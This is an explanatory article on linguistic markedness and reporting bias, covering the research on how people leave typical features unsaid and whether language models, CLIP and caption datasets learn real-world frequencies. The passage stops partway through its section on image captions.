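# How markedness and reporting bias shape what generative models treat as normal

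## What do "marked" and "unmarked" mean, and why is the default left unsaid?

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something occurs and how often people mention it. Most bananas in shops are yellow, yet people seldom write "yellow banana" because readers already picture a yellow one. They are more likely to mention the color when a banana is green. Someone who knew bananas only from written descriptions, and assumed those descriptions were a fair sample, would think green ones more common than they are. Generative models are in roughly that position, because they learn from sentences and picture captions written for people who had already seen bananas. Some models overestimate how common unusual things are as a result, and others treat one kind of person, place or object as the standard case.

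In linguistics, when two things contrast, the marked one gets special signalling and people understand the unmarked one without it. "Lioness" has an ending that "lion" lacks. "Gay wedding" has an adjective, while most people call the wedding of a man and a woman simply a wedding. A default is what a person or a model assumes or produces when nobody has specified anything, such as yellow for bananas. That definition is enough for comparing people with models, though theorists of meaning also use "default" in several other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* lists the statistically common reading of a sentence, the predictable one, the salient one and the one that comes to mind automatically, and finds no consensus on what properties a default must have.

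### From speech sounds to kinds of people

Nikolai Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson, two linguists of the Prague School, introduced markedness in the 1930s. Trubetzkoy studied pairs of speech sounds in which one sound has a feature that the other lacks, and he called that feature a *Merkmal*, German for "mark". To decide which sound is marked, he looked at places where a language stops distinguishing the two. German has both d and t, but only t is possible at the end of a syllable, so *Rad* (wheel) and *Rat* (advice) sound alike. The sound that remains, t, is the unmarked member. According to Bybee's *Markedness*, Trubetzkoy also predicted that the unmarked sound would occur more often in continuous speech, even after allowing for the places where it is the only option.

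Jakobson applied the idea to meaning. One of his examples was the Russian pair *osël*, "donkey", and *oslica*, "female donkey". The marked word specifies the sex. The unmarked word leaves it open, so a speaker can use it for any donkey. But a Russian who hears "Is that an *oslica*?" can also answer "No, an *osël*", where the same word means a male. The unmarked term has a general reading, on which the feature is irrelevant, and a specific reading, on which the feature is absent. English "lion" works in much the same way beside "lioness". This double reading makes defaults easy to miss, because a speaker can say "lion" without saying anything false about lionesses, while the listener may well picture a male with a mane.

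In 1966 the linguist Joseph Greenberg supported the theory with counts from Sanskrit, Latin, Russian and French texts, in which singular nouns outnumbered plural ones by about three to one. Across languages, the singular also tends to have no ending. Greenberg noticed the same asymmetry in the names peoples use for themselves. In Maidu, a Native American language of California, *majdy* means both "human being" and "Maidu person". Terms for everyone else add a word, so a white person is a *wolem majdy*.

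Jakobson had suspected from the start that the pattern applied to culture as well as grammar, in pairs such as life and death or working day and holiday. Linda Waugh, a linguist who worked with him, extended the list in 1982 to male and female, white and black, sighted and blind, hearing and deaf, heterosexual and homosexual. The linguist Deborah Tannen explained the idea for general readers in a 1993 essay, arguing that a man can dress for work without anyone reading anything into it, while people find a message in whatever a woman does with her hair, shoes or surname. In 1998 the sociologist Wayne Brekhus used the terms to complain that his own discipline studied marked groups and left the unmarked ones unexamined.

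### Twelve senses of one word

In *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)*, Haspelmath (2006) counted twelve senses in which linguists had used "markedness", sorted them into four groups, and recommended giving the term up.

| Group | What "marked" means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity (3 senses) | Has an extra specification in sound, meaning or form | The English past tense has *-ed*; the present has no such ending |
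| Difficulty (3 senses) | Harder to pronounce, to inflect or to think | The plural is said to take more mental effort than the singular |
| Abnormality (5 senses) | Rare in texts, in the world or across languages; restricted in where it can occur; or a departure from a grammar's default setting | Objects that refer back to the subject, as in "she saw herself", are rare in texts |
| Correlation of several dimensions (1 sense) | Comes out as marked on many of these counts together | The dual (a form for exactly two) is more marked than the plural, and the plural more than the singular |

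Part of the complaint is that linguists slide from one sense to another without noticing. Another part is that frequency alone usually explains the patterns in grammar and vocabulary. People shorten what they say often and name rarer things by adding words to the common names, so a hen's egg is an "egg" and an ostrich's is an "ostrich egg". Haspelmath uses Latin and Sanskrit to argue against the reverse explanation, that short forms become frequent because they are short. In both languages, the plural is usually no longer than the singular but is still much rarer.

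The best evidence for the frequency account is that the unmarked term can change when frequencies change. English has "priest" and "priestess", but "nurse" and "male nurse". In several Mayan languages of Mexico, *čih* meant "deer", and when Europeans brought sheep, speakers called them "cotton deer". Sheep then became the more important animal. In Tenejapa Tzeltal, one of these languages, *čih* on its own now means "sheep", and deer are called "wild" *čih*. Defaults also vary by region, because they depend on the community of speakers rather than on the thing being named. Horn's *Economy and Redundancy in a Dualistic Model of Natural Language* notes that in the American North "potatoes" are the Irish kind and sweet potatoes need their adjective, while in the South "potatoes" are sweet and the others are "Irish potatoes".

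Bybee agrees that "marked" has often come to mean little more than "unexpected", but she attributes the asymmetries to a mixture of frequency, meaning and the historical sources of the forms. Haspelmath himself uses difficulty of pronunciation to explain much of what happens with speech sounds. So frequency explains a great deal of markedness in words and endings, and somewhat less elsewhere.

He also shows that a two-way split into marked and unmarked is too coarse, because unmarked words differ in how strongly they favour one kind of referent. "I saw a lion" can be true if the animal was a lioness. A German speaker who saw one particular woman doctor has to say *Ärztin* rather than *Arzt*, "doctor", yet the plural *Ärzte* can cover a mixed group. "King" never covers queens.

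Haspelmath distinguishes frequency in texts from frequency in the world, and the two often differ. People write "eat" far more often than "go to the bathroom", though they presumably do both about equally often. They mention dogs more than beetles, though the world has many more beetles. He argues that, strictly speaking, only frequency in speech matters to a grammarian. But the difference is a problem for any person or machine trying to learn about the world from what people write.

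Here, "marked" describes the member of a contrast that gets an extra signal, such as an ending or an adjective, whether or not that member is rare. This is close to what Haspelmath calls overt coding, extended from word endings to whole phrases. "Typicality" means how well a feature or an example fits what people expect of its category. Defining the terms separately makes it possible to measure whether people actually mark what is rare or atypical.

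### Why nobody says "yellow banana"

The standard explanation starts from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that conversation works because people expect one another to cooperate. He divided this expectation into four groups of maxims: quality (say what is true and what you have evidence for), quantity (give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear, brief and orderly). Under the maxim of quantity, "yellow banana" gives too much information when any banana would do, while "banana" may give too little if the banana is green and the listener will be looking for something yellow.

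Horn treats the maxim of quality as basic and reduces the rest to two opposed pressures on the speaker: to say as much as possible, which protects the hearer, and to say no more than necessary, which protects the speaker. When a language has both a short and a long way of saying roughly the same thing, these pressures lead to what Horn calls the division of pragmatic labour, in which the short form describes the stereotypical situation and the long form covers the others. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests a gun, while "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests a less direct cause, perhaps a loosened saddle. "Pale red" suggests a shade that is not quite pink, because a speaker who meant pink would have said so. Similarly, "my father's wife" suggests someone other than the speaker's mother.

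Horn cautions that speakers always have a reason for choosing a longer form, but the reason varies, which is easy to forget when counting adjectives. He cites a newspaper report on a training course for the spouses of American diplomats, which mentioned "four other male spouses". The reporter wrote "male spouses" instead of "husbands" because most spouses on the course were women. The extra word reflected what was usual in that group, not what husbands are like.

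van Rooy's *Signalling Games Select Horn Strategies* discusses Prashant Parikh's quantitative model of why the short form goes to the usual case. In a version adapted to bananas, the banana is yellow with probability 0.8 and green with probability 0.2, and only the speaker can see which it is. The speaker can say "banana", which is short but could mean either, or "yellow banana" or "green banana", which are longer but unambiguous. The speaker and listener each score 1 if the listener understands the short form, ½ if the listener understands a long form, and 0 if the listener guesses wrong.

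If speakers say "banana" for yellow ones and "green banana" for green ones, the expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9. If they instead say "banana" for green ones and "yellow banana" for yellow ones, it is 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Always naming the colour scores 0.5, and always saying just "banana", with the listener guessing yellow, scores 0.8. The first habit scores highest because speakers add the extra word only in the rarer case.

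The reversed habit is worse, but it is also stable, because once two speakers have adopted it, neither can do better by changing alone. Sensible choices within a single conversation therefore don't fully explain why speakers follow Horn's rule instead. Van Rooy treats the rule as a convention and proposes that evolutionary pressure on languages could have established it.

A listener who knows the convention can infer meaning from what the speaker leaves out. If she hears "banana", she can infer that the banana is yellow, because a cooperative speaker would probably have mentioned it if the banana were green. Stephen Levinson, another linguist in Grice's tradition, condensed such reasoning into three rules of thumb, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The first is "What isn't said, isn't." The second is that a simple expression stands for the stereotypical example, and the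 third is that something described in an abnormal way is not normal.

Haspelmath explains the Maidu word *majdy* in the same way. The word needs only one meaning, "human being". A Maidu listener infers "one of us", since a speaker who meant an outsider would have used the special phrase. This inference is only a presumption, and the speaker can cancel it by adding "but not from our tribe". If it is repeated often enough, though, it can become the word's meaning. "America", for example, once named the whole continent, but today a person from Brazil can no longer say in ordinary English "I'm from America, more specifically from South America".

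This depends on the speaker and listener sharing an expectation. The listener can fill in "yellow" because she already knows what bananas look like. Someone who doesn't know can't infer the colour from its omission, and may be misled when the speaker does name a colour.

### What speakers do when somebody counts

Psychologists have tested the idea by having people describe objects whose colours the experimenters control. This lets them calculate a mention rate, which is how often speakers mention a feature when it is present. Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015), in *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, showed Dutch speakers a grid of six objects and asked them to describe one so that a partner could pick it out. The target was always the only object of its kind, so speakers could say "the tomato" without giving its colour. A separate group had rated how characteristic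 each colour was of each object, from red tomatoes at the top of the scale to a blue pepper at the bottom.

Speakers named the colour more often when its typicality rating was lower, with a correlation of −0.86 across 42 targets. In a second experiment, 31 speakers mentioned colour 75.3% of the time for atypically coloured objects and 14.3% of the time for typically coloured ones. No speaker went against the pattern. A program that estimates how much each part of an image stands out found no difference between the two sets, so the atypical colours were not simply brighter. The effect was somewhat weaker for objects with a distinctive shape, such as lobsters, which people can recognise without relying much on colour. *When redundancy is useful* (2019) also found, using yellow, brown and blue bananas, that speakers were less likely to mention more typical colours.

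These rates can be used to calculate how much a listener learns from an omission. Suppose 90 of 100 objects have their typical colour. At the rates from the second Dutch experiment, speakers would leave the colour out for about 77 of those 90 and about 2.5 of the other 10. Of the roughly 80 objects described without a colour, 97% would be typical, so the omission raises the probability that an object is typical from 90% to 97%. If speakers named typical and atypical colours at the same rate, the omission would not change that probability.

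However, people are far less sparing with words than the maxim of quantity suggests. Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?*, had English and Spanish speakers ask for clothes to dress a paper doll. Each display held four different garments, so "the dress" was always enough. When the garments had four different colours, English speakers added the unnecessary colour word in 95% of requests and Spanish speakers in 59%. When all four garments were the same colour, so naming it could not help the search, the rates were 37% and 5%. In a parallel task with geometrical figures in mixed colours, the rates were 46% and 14%.

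Rubio-Fernández concludes that colour words are often useful even when they are not needed to identify the object. They speed up the search for it, especially in English, where they come before the noun. People also care more about the colour of clothes than of triangles. *Overspecification of color, pattern, and size* adds that speakers are more likely to mention colour unnecessarily than size, so results about colour may not carry over to other features.

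Her second experiment tested typicality again, with 29 Spanish speakers and grids of twelve objects. Participants named the colour of atypically coloured objects, such as a pink banana, 14% of the time. The rate rose to 67% among participants whom the experimenter had falsely warned that earlier speakers had caused confusion by being unclear. With or without the warning, nobody named the colour of objects in their stereotypical colour, such as an orange carrot.

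Speakers in both the Dutch and the Spanish experiments named atypical colours more often than typical ones. The difference varied greatly with the language, the kind of object and how much the speaker worried about being misunderstood. Text is probably a fair guide to features that have no strong default, such as the colour of a shirt, but a poor guide to those that do. The speakers were describing fruit, animals and clothes, so the experiments don't show whether people follow the same pattern when describing a stranger's race or sexuality.

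Children are an important case because they are still learning what is typical. In *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical*, Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky (2020) used home recordings of 64 Chicago-area children and their caregivers, made every four months from 14 to 58 months of age. They took 1,901 adjective-noun pairs from the parents' speech and had people rate each on a seven-point scale for how common the combination is, such as how common it is for a cow to be brown. Weighted by use, the ratings averaged about three-quarters of a point below the middle of the scale, which stood for "about half the time". The average was below the middle at every age. Parents of the youngest children did mention typical features relatively more often. Similarly, *Brown Bear, Brown Bear, What Do You See?* reports an experiment in which adults used more redundant colour words when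 speaking to a child than to another adult.

The recordings are weaker evidence than the laboratory work because a parent who named colours at random would also score below the middle of the scale. Shoes, for example, come in many colours, so almost any colour a parent mentions will be true of fewer than half of all shoes. The ratings also cover only what parents said. Without a count of the orange carrots that went by without comment, we cannot calculate how often parents mention colour. The parents' figures are believable because they agree with experiments in which researchers controlled which objects were present.

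Listeners seem to know that speakers are selective. Bergey and Yurovsky (2021), in *Listeners use descriptive contrast to disambiguate novel referents*, report that people infer what an unfamiliar category is like from how someone describes one member. For example, if a speaker calls an unfamiliar object tall, listeners infer that others of its kind are probably shorter. Bergey's dissertation, *Remarkable Features* (2023), considers together how speakers mention what is remarkable and how listeners use what they mention to infer what is typical.

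A program that only tracks which words occur near each other makes no such correction. Bergey and colleagues trained one such program, a simple neural network called word2vec, on the same parental speech. How close it placed an adjective to a noun barely correlated with how typical people judged the pair to be (0.03). A version trained on Wikipedia reached only 0.25. The result shows that typicality is hard to recover from nearby words this way, but it does not settle what a larger model can recover, because word2vec dates from 2013 and is tiny by present standards.

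### Four kinds of model

Researchers have looked for reporting bias in four kinds of system, and an omission has a different effect in each.

A language model works with text alone. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word) from the words before it. Chatbots are language models trained further to follow instructions and answer helpfully. To find a language model's default, a researcher can give it the start of a sentence, such as "The colour of the banana is", and check the probability it assigns to each possible continuation, or ask it for a story about a doctor and see what sort of doctor it describes.

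A contrastive model learns from images paired with captions. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One part of it turns an image into a list of numbers and another does the same for a text. Training adjusts both parts so that an image scores higher with its own caption than with the captions of other images. CLIP produces scores rather than text or images, which makes it useful for searching and labelling pictures. One direct way to measure markedness in a model is to give CLIP a photograph of a man and compare its score for "a photo of a person" with its score for "a photo of a man".

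Contrastive models are one kind of vision-language model, a model that learns from images and text together. Other kinds generate text. Their developers typically connect an image-reading component, often one trained the way CLIP was, to a language model, so that the whole system can describe a photograph or answer questions about it. Its answers draw on both the picture and the patterns it learned from text, which may conflict if, for example, the picture shows a green banana.

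A text-to-image system turns words into pictures using an image generator trained on captioned images. Many generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, with the user's prompt guiding each step. In some products, a language model first rewrites the prompt and adds detail, which is called prompt revision. A default in the final picture can therefore come from the rewriting as well as from the image generator.

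A writer can mention a banana without giving its colour, but a picture of the banana has to show it in some colour. Similarly, a prompt such as "a photo of a person" doesn't specify sex, age or skin colour, but a text-to-image system still has to draw someone with a particular appearance.

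## What does text leave out, and do language models make up for it?

The experiments with tomatoes and paper dolls involved a few objects at a time. To find out whether the same habits distort text on the scale that language models learn from, researchers have to compare how often people write about something with how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme tried this in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), using Google's counts of word sequences in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appears 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. "Was late" appears 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. "Won the race" is more than six times as common as "lost the race", though most races have more losers than winners.

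The exact ratios mean little, because they depend on the choice of words. The count for "murdered" includes phrases like "the murdered man", the count for "breathed" misses "breathing", and "inhaled" is more common than "breathed". But no choice of verb form would bring the ratio of murder to breathing in text close to the real one.

Crashes make a better test, because the US government counts them. The last column here divides the mentions by the crashes.

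| | US crashes, 2006 | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

Per mile, a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to crash as a plane, yet people wrote about plane crashes more than twice as often. The text also covers other years and countries, so the last column isn't a true mention rate, but that mismatch is far too small to explain the gap between 0.4 and 7,300.

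Gordon and Van Durme wrote for people who built programs to collect general knowledge from text. Those programs usually treated a claim as more reliable the more often it appeared. One of them, Knext, had extracted almost a million instances of the claim that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 of the claim that a person may have a spleen.

### Five hypotheses about what people report

Gordon and Van Durme offered five hypotheses to explain the gap:

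1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. They write "a man with one leg" but not "a man with two legs".
2. People report what they value, even when it is unsurprising. An account of a forest fire will give the number of homes destroyed and people hurt, but probably not the number of chipmunks.
3. People leave out oddities that don't matter. A scratch on the left bicep may be rarer than a pregnancy, but hardly anyone would mention it.
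4. The bias varies by genre. Sports pages over-report matches, and other newspapers over-report other things.
5. People almost never state some of the most basic knowledge, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. They are born with it, or learn it from handling things or as part of learning the language.

Only the first of these follows from Grice's maxim of quantity. The second and third depend on what interests people, which rules out a simple correction. If people mentioned things purely because they were rare, a program could recover the real frequencies by inverting the counts. But people write about murder because it is terrible as well as rare, and they don't write about scratches.

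Word frequencies in text can also reflect the right ranking but the wrong proportions. "Brown hair" appears 594,997 times and "red hair" 382,989 times, a much smaller gap than the one between the actual numbers of brown-haired and red-haired people. A model could learn from this that brown hair is more common and still badly overestimate red. Some programs need the distorted figures anyway. Software that works out the grammar of a sentence needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", not on how often cats actually meow.

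### What the first neural models did with the gap

A table of word counts has a zero for anything nobody wrote, but a neural language model generalises from similar sentences, so it might fill some of the gaps. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested three models prominent at the time: BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a missing word, and GPT-2, which predicts the next one. They used published US statistics to estimate how often a person does or undergoes various things in a lifetime, from blinking to being murdered, and compared those estimates with the models' scores for completions of phrases such as "The person is".

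Overall, the models estimated the frequency of actions and events less accurately than raw word counts did. Shwartz and Choi measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. It was 2.94 for Google's word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models gave better estimates than the counts for some common actions that people seldom write about, such as blinking and eating, but worse ones for thinking and breathing. They also exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text does. BERT's top completion of "The person is" was "killed". Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT may overestimate death because it learned from Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, which learned from the web, overestimated arrests and murders.

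Stories showed the same mixture. Given the prompt "The man turned on the faucet. As a result," the largest version of GPT-2 continued with water flowing into the bathtub under one setting and with the man's blood spraying everywhere under another.

As Shwartz and Choi acknowledge, a model's score for a word is not an estimate of how often something happens. Almost nobody follows "The person is" with "breathing", so a model that predicted human writing perfectly would fail this test. The test shows that next-word predictions are a poor guide to real frequencies, which matters because people were using them that way, but the models may still have contained better information.

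Shwartz and Choi also tested colours, but their answer key came from Wikipedia, where the colour most often attached to "banana" was green, so a model could score well by reproducing reporting bias. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) avoided this by asking online workers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours. They converted the ratings into percentages and sorted the objects into 198 with a single typical colour (carrots), 208 with a few (apples) and 115 that could be any colour (shirts).

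In Google's collection of millions of digitised books, a colour word came directly before the name of a single-colour object 5.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for objects with a few typical colours and 20.3% for objects that can be any colour. "Green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana". The Dutch speakers showed the same pattern in the laboratory.

Paik and colleagues then asked versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, to complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.63 with the word counts for all three groups of objects. Their average correlation with people's judgments was lower, at 0.40 for single-colour objects, 0.42 for objects with a few colours and 0.43 for objects of any colour. The study is therefore good evidence that these models' answers matched text more closely than people's judgments,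 but weak evidence that the models did especially badly on single-colour objects, which have the strongest default.

Paik and colleagues also trained a small network to read colours out of each model's internal representations. For objects it had not seen, its predictions had an average correlation with people's judgments of 0.64 using CLIP, which had learned from pictures, and about 0.55 using the best text-only models. They concluded that training on text alone, by its nature, limits what a model can learn about language.

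### Larger models got the colours right

*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) soon overturned that conclusion for colour. It tested much bigger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the same 521 objects. For bananas, the prompt was "It is known that most bananas have the color", and the model had to choose one of the eleven colours. Some runs began with five solved examples. The table gives the percentage of single-colour objects for which each model's top choice matched people's.

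| Source of answer | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts from Google's books | – | 43.9 | – |
| RoBERTa | 335 million | 42.9 | – |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 30.8 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 39.9 | 53.5 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 71.2 | 82.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 34.8 | 53.0 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44.4 | 73.2 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53.0 | 80.8 |

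Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The GPT-3 sizes are outside estimates. If anything, the table understates the improvement, because the RoBERTa figure uses the best of ten wordings for each object, while the larger models had only one. Liu and colleagues examined ten PaLM errors and judged only one, a red picnic basket, to be a clear mistake. The rest had more to do with ambiguous questions or the way the dataset was built.

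As GPT-3 grew, its answers when given five examples became more like people's judgments. That correlation kept rising, from 0.25 to 0.62, while the correlation with the word counts rose from 0.42 to 0.57 and then slipped to 0.56. A small model hasn't yet learned the word counts, a medium one has, and a large one gets closer to people's judgments without matching the counts any better.

How the large models did it is less clear. Word counts include a colour only when it appears next to its object, and Liu and colleagues point out that a book may give an object's usual colour in a longer passage. People may also use "most" mainly with typical colours, in which case the prompt itself helped. Either way, the information was in the text, and counting adjacent words was a poor way to extract it. The "green banana" problem comes partly from how people use adjectives, since people who would never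 ask for a yellow banana will still write that bananas turn yellow as they ripen.

### How text gives away what it does not assert

Writers reveal a good deal about what is normal without asserting it. One way is through presupposition, or what a sentence takes for granted. "Both my legs hurt" makes sense only if the speaker has two legs. Gordon and Van Durme give other examples. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least daily. Nobody would bother to write "The tree had no branches" if trees didn't usually have them.

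These clues vary in quality. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" suggests that pencils aren't always blue, but not what colour they usually are. Passing references are also skewed, since writers mention a "plane that crashed" much more often than a "plane that landed".

The models of 2020 could not make much use of such clues. When Shwartz and Choi had models choose the likelier cause or effect of an event, adding sentences like "but it didn't break" to the options usually lowered accuracy. One model rated as plausible a statement that a cook ran out of onions but, for some reason, the cook's eyes did not water. It had learned to associate onions with watering eyes but failed to account for the negation.

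Omissions are also informative. Colour words come before nouns like "carrot" about a quarter as often as before nouns like "shirt", so a reader who had never seen either object could guess that carrots have a usual colour and shirts don't. The reader would still have to learn from other sentences that carrots are orange.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) turned this kind of reasoning into a proof about entailment in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. They were answering the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who had argued that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning connects words to the world.

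In the simplest case, a speaker picks true sentences at random. Suppose John has no cats, one cat or two, each with probability 1/3. The speaker can say "John has a cat" (meaning at least one), say "John has two cats", or stop. If John has two cats, all three options are open. If he has one, the speaker can say "John has a cat" or stop, and if he has none, the speaker can only stop.

The probability of hearing "two cats" and then "a cat" is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, the same as hearing "two cats" twice, because "a cat" is true whenever "two cats" is. Hearing "a cat" and then "two cats" also has probability 1/27, but hearing "a cat" twice has probability 13/108, more than three times as much, because it can also happen when John has one cat. Someone who knew nothing about cats or numbers could work out from these probabilities alone which sentence entails the other.

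Real speakers don't choose at random, so Merrill and colleagues next assume a speaker who follows Grice, and balances being informative against being brief. Having said *x*, in a situation *w*, the speaker says *y* with a probability proportional to

exp(α × *I*(*y* | *x*; *w*) − *c*(*y*)).

Here *I* is how much *y* adds to what the listener already knows from *x*, *c* is the effort of saying *y*, and α sets how much the speaker cares about informing the listener. If *x* entails *y*, then *y* adds nothing and *I* is zero, exactly as it is when the speaker says *y* twice in a row. In both cases only the effort of saying *y* is left. It follows that *x* entails *y* exactly when

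*p*(*x*, then *y*) / *p*(*x*, then stop) = *p*(*y*, then *y*) / *p*(*y*, then stop).

"I have two cats. I have a cat." is strange in the same way as "I have a cat. I have a cat." Every term in the equation is the probability of some text, so an ideal language model, one with all the probabilities right, contains the answer.

No actual model is ideal. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailments between four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would require about 10 billion sentences, roughly what GPT-3 trained on. Ten-word sentences would require ten million times more. A trained model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but training does little to make its estimates accurate for the sentences the test needs, because people so rarely say the same thing twice in a row. The method worked to some extent on an artificial language with seven sentences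 and three possible situations. The researchers later added a correction that the test can also report an entailment when *y* very nearly contradicts *x*.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the equation on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard collections of human-labelled sentence pairs. The scores separated entailments from other pairs well above chance, and better models generally separated them better. However, a sentence entailed by the one before it was more likely to come next, while the theory predicted it would be less likely. The predicted direction did hold for some constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or".

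The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts. The researchers searched books, Wikipedia, news, restaurant reviews and online answers for sentences already entailed by the preceding five. These made up between about 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences, depending on the source. The researchers estimated that the figure would be less than 0.01% if speakers always avoided redundancy. About 44% of the examples were repetitions, often for emphasis, as when a reviewer complained of a lemon in a beer and added "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. The researchers think that conclusions may explain the reversal, because writers often give the reasons for something before stating it. They could not rule out that the models were misjudging the probabilities.

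This resembles what Rubio-Fernández found with colour words. People do leave out the obvious, but they also state it when they want to be clear or emphatic, so no single rule can recover facts from omissions. Even if speakers aren't perfectly economical, the 2022 proof still supports a weaker claim, that meanings are recoverable in principle as long as different meanings would lead people to write different things. It doesn't show how to recover them. Defaults are looser than entailments, since a banana can be green, but the same should hold for them because people would write different sentences about bananas if most bananas were blue.

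### How well current models judge what is common

Current models have no trouble with the colour of a banana. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a paper on image captions, credits large collections of explicitly stated common-sense facts with overcoming this kind of problem in text. At least for colour, though, GPT-3 and PaLM got the answers right without being given them in that form. Judging how often things happen is now the harder problem, and results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed and depend heavily on how researchers ask.

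*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that asking a model a question does not close the gap between word probabilities and real frequencies, because the probabilities then reflect what would make a good answer. Word probabilities can also fail to distinguish possible events from impossible ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared models' scores for sentences describing typical, unusual and impossible events. Yi-1.5-9B scored a typical event higher than an impossible one 99% of the time when the impossible sentence ended in a word unrelated to the topic. When the impossible sentence ended in a related word and the unusual one did not, the model scored the unusual event higher only 23% of the time, much worse than guessing. As in the onion example, relatedness affected the scores more than possibility did.

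Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, compared models with ten large datasets on the US population, covering topics such as income, diabetes, drug use and crime. They report that models "perform poorly overall". In one method, they ask a question such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" many times, or read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and compare the split with the survey. This test is demanding, and what it measures is slightly odd, because if the true rate were 20%, a model with that exact figure available could sensibly answer "no" every time and would score badly. They also use a second method, which they call likelihood prompting, so this objection doesn't invalidate the whole result.

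*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) reports 28,800 simulated responses from four models to the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. The models' scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every demographic group that had national survey data for comparison. Reporting bias would produce this error, since people write about depression far more than about feeling all right. But a request to fill in a depression questionnaire may also suggest a depressed person, and the comparison with survey data can't separate the two explanations.

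Models do better when asked directly for a number. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) had models estimate the probabilities that go into a forecast of ransomware attacks. Their estimates were within 6% of human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. However, the models were less consistent than the experts and sometimes estimated that AI would have a smaller effect on a harder task than on an easier one. The experts' own estimates may also be distorted in the same way, since experts too read more about attacks than about periods without them.

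Attitudes to risk are separate from estimates of it. *Rationality Check!* (2025) found that models expressed far more worry than people did about moral and health risks. Developers train chatbots to be cautious on these subjects, so the difference may have little to do with how often people write about accidents.

*Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of typicality. Largely with a language model's help, the researchers wrote 2,354 everyday situations, each with a more typical and a less typical follow-up. For example, someone who thanks their boss typically means it, and is less typically in tears. Three people rated how likely each follow-up was, and the researchers compared the majority view with answers from ten models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. GPT-5.4,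 given time to reason, did best, with 0.43 on the typical follow-ups and 0.51 on the atypical ones. No other combination of model and method passed 0.4 on both.

That is moderate agreement, and the human ratings used as the standard were themselves noisy. Each was a majority of three, and people rated the typical follow-up likely and the atypical one unlikely in only 36% of the newly written situations. The ratings are also opinions about frequency rather than counts. Kappa doesn't show the direction of disagreements, so the low scores could come from overrating unusual events, underrating them or neither.

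Chi and colleagues also tested what happens when a speaker states the obvious. People told that Anahita thanked her boss "and hey, guess what, she meant it!" tend to infer that she usually doesn't mean it. They are more likely to do so when the speaker adds emphasis, or when the inference reflects badly on someone. Models drew similar inferences mainly when they were large and reasoned step by step before answering. Chi and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to the ratings, because a model can't recognize that someone is stating the obvious if it is wrong about what is obvious.

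## What do captions leave out, and do vision-language models make up for it?

Researchers had to use crash statistics and estimates of how often people blink to find out what writers leave out of text. Omissions from captions are easier to find because anyone can check a caption against the photograph. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) did this in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* with COCO, Microsoft's collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Each photograph has five human-written captions, and annotators drew boxes around the objects in it. For 73 kinds of object, the researchers could work out how often an object was boxed but not mentioned.

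People mentioned the most neglected kind of object in only about half of the photographs that showed it, even though a mention in any one of a photograph's five captions counted. For many kinds of object, most of the examples people left out were small or medium-sized in the picture, but size isn't the only reason. Two photographs both show a bicycle, but people mention it in only one, probably because it hardly matters to the other scene. This fits Gordon and Van Durme's hypothesis that people report what interests them. In another pair, someone describes a scooter as yellow but nobody describes the bananas that way, which fits Grice's maxim of quantity.

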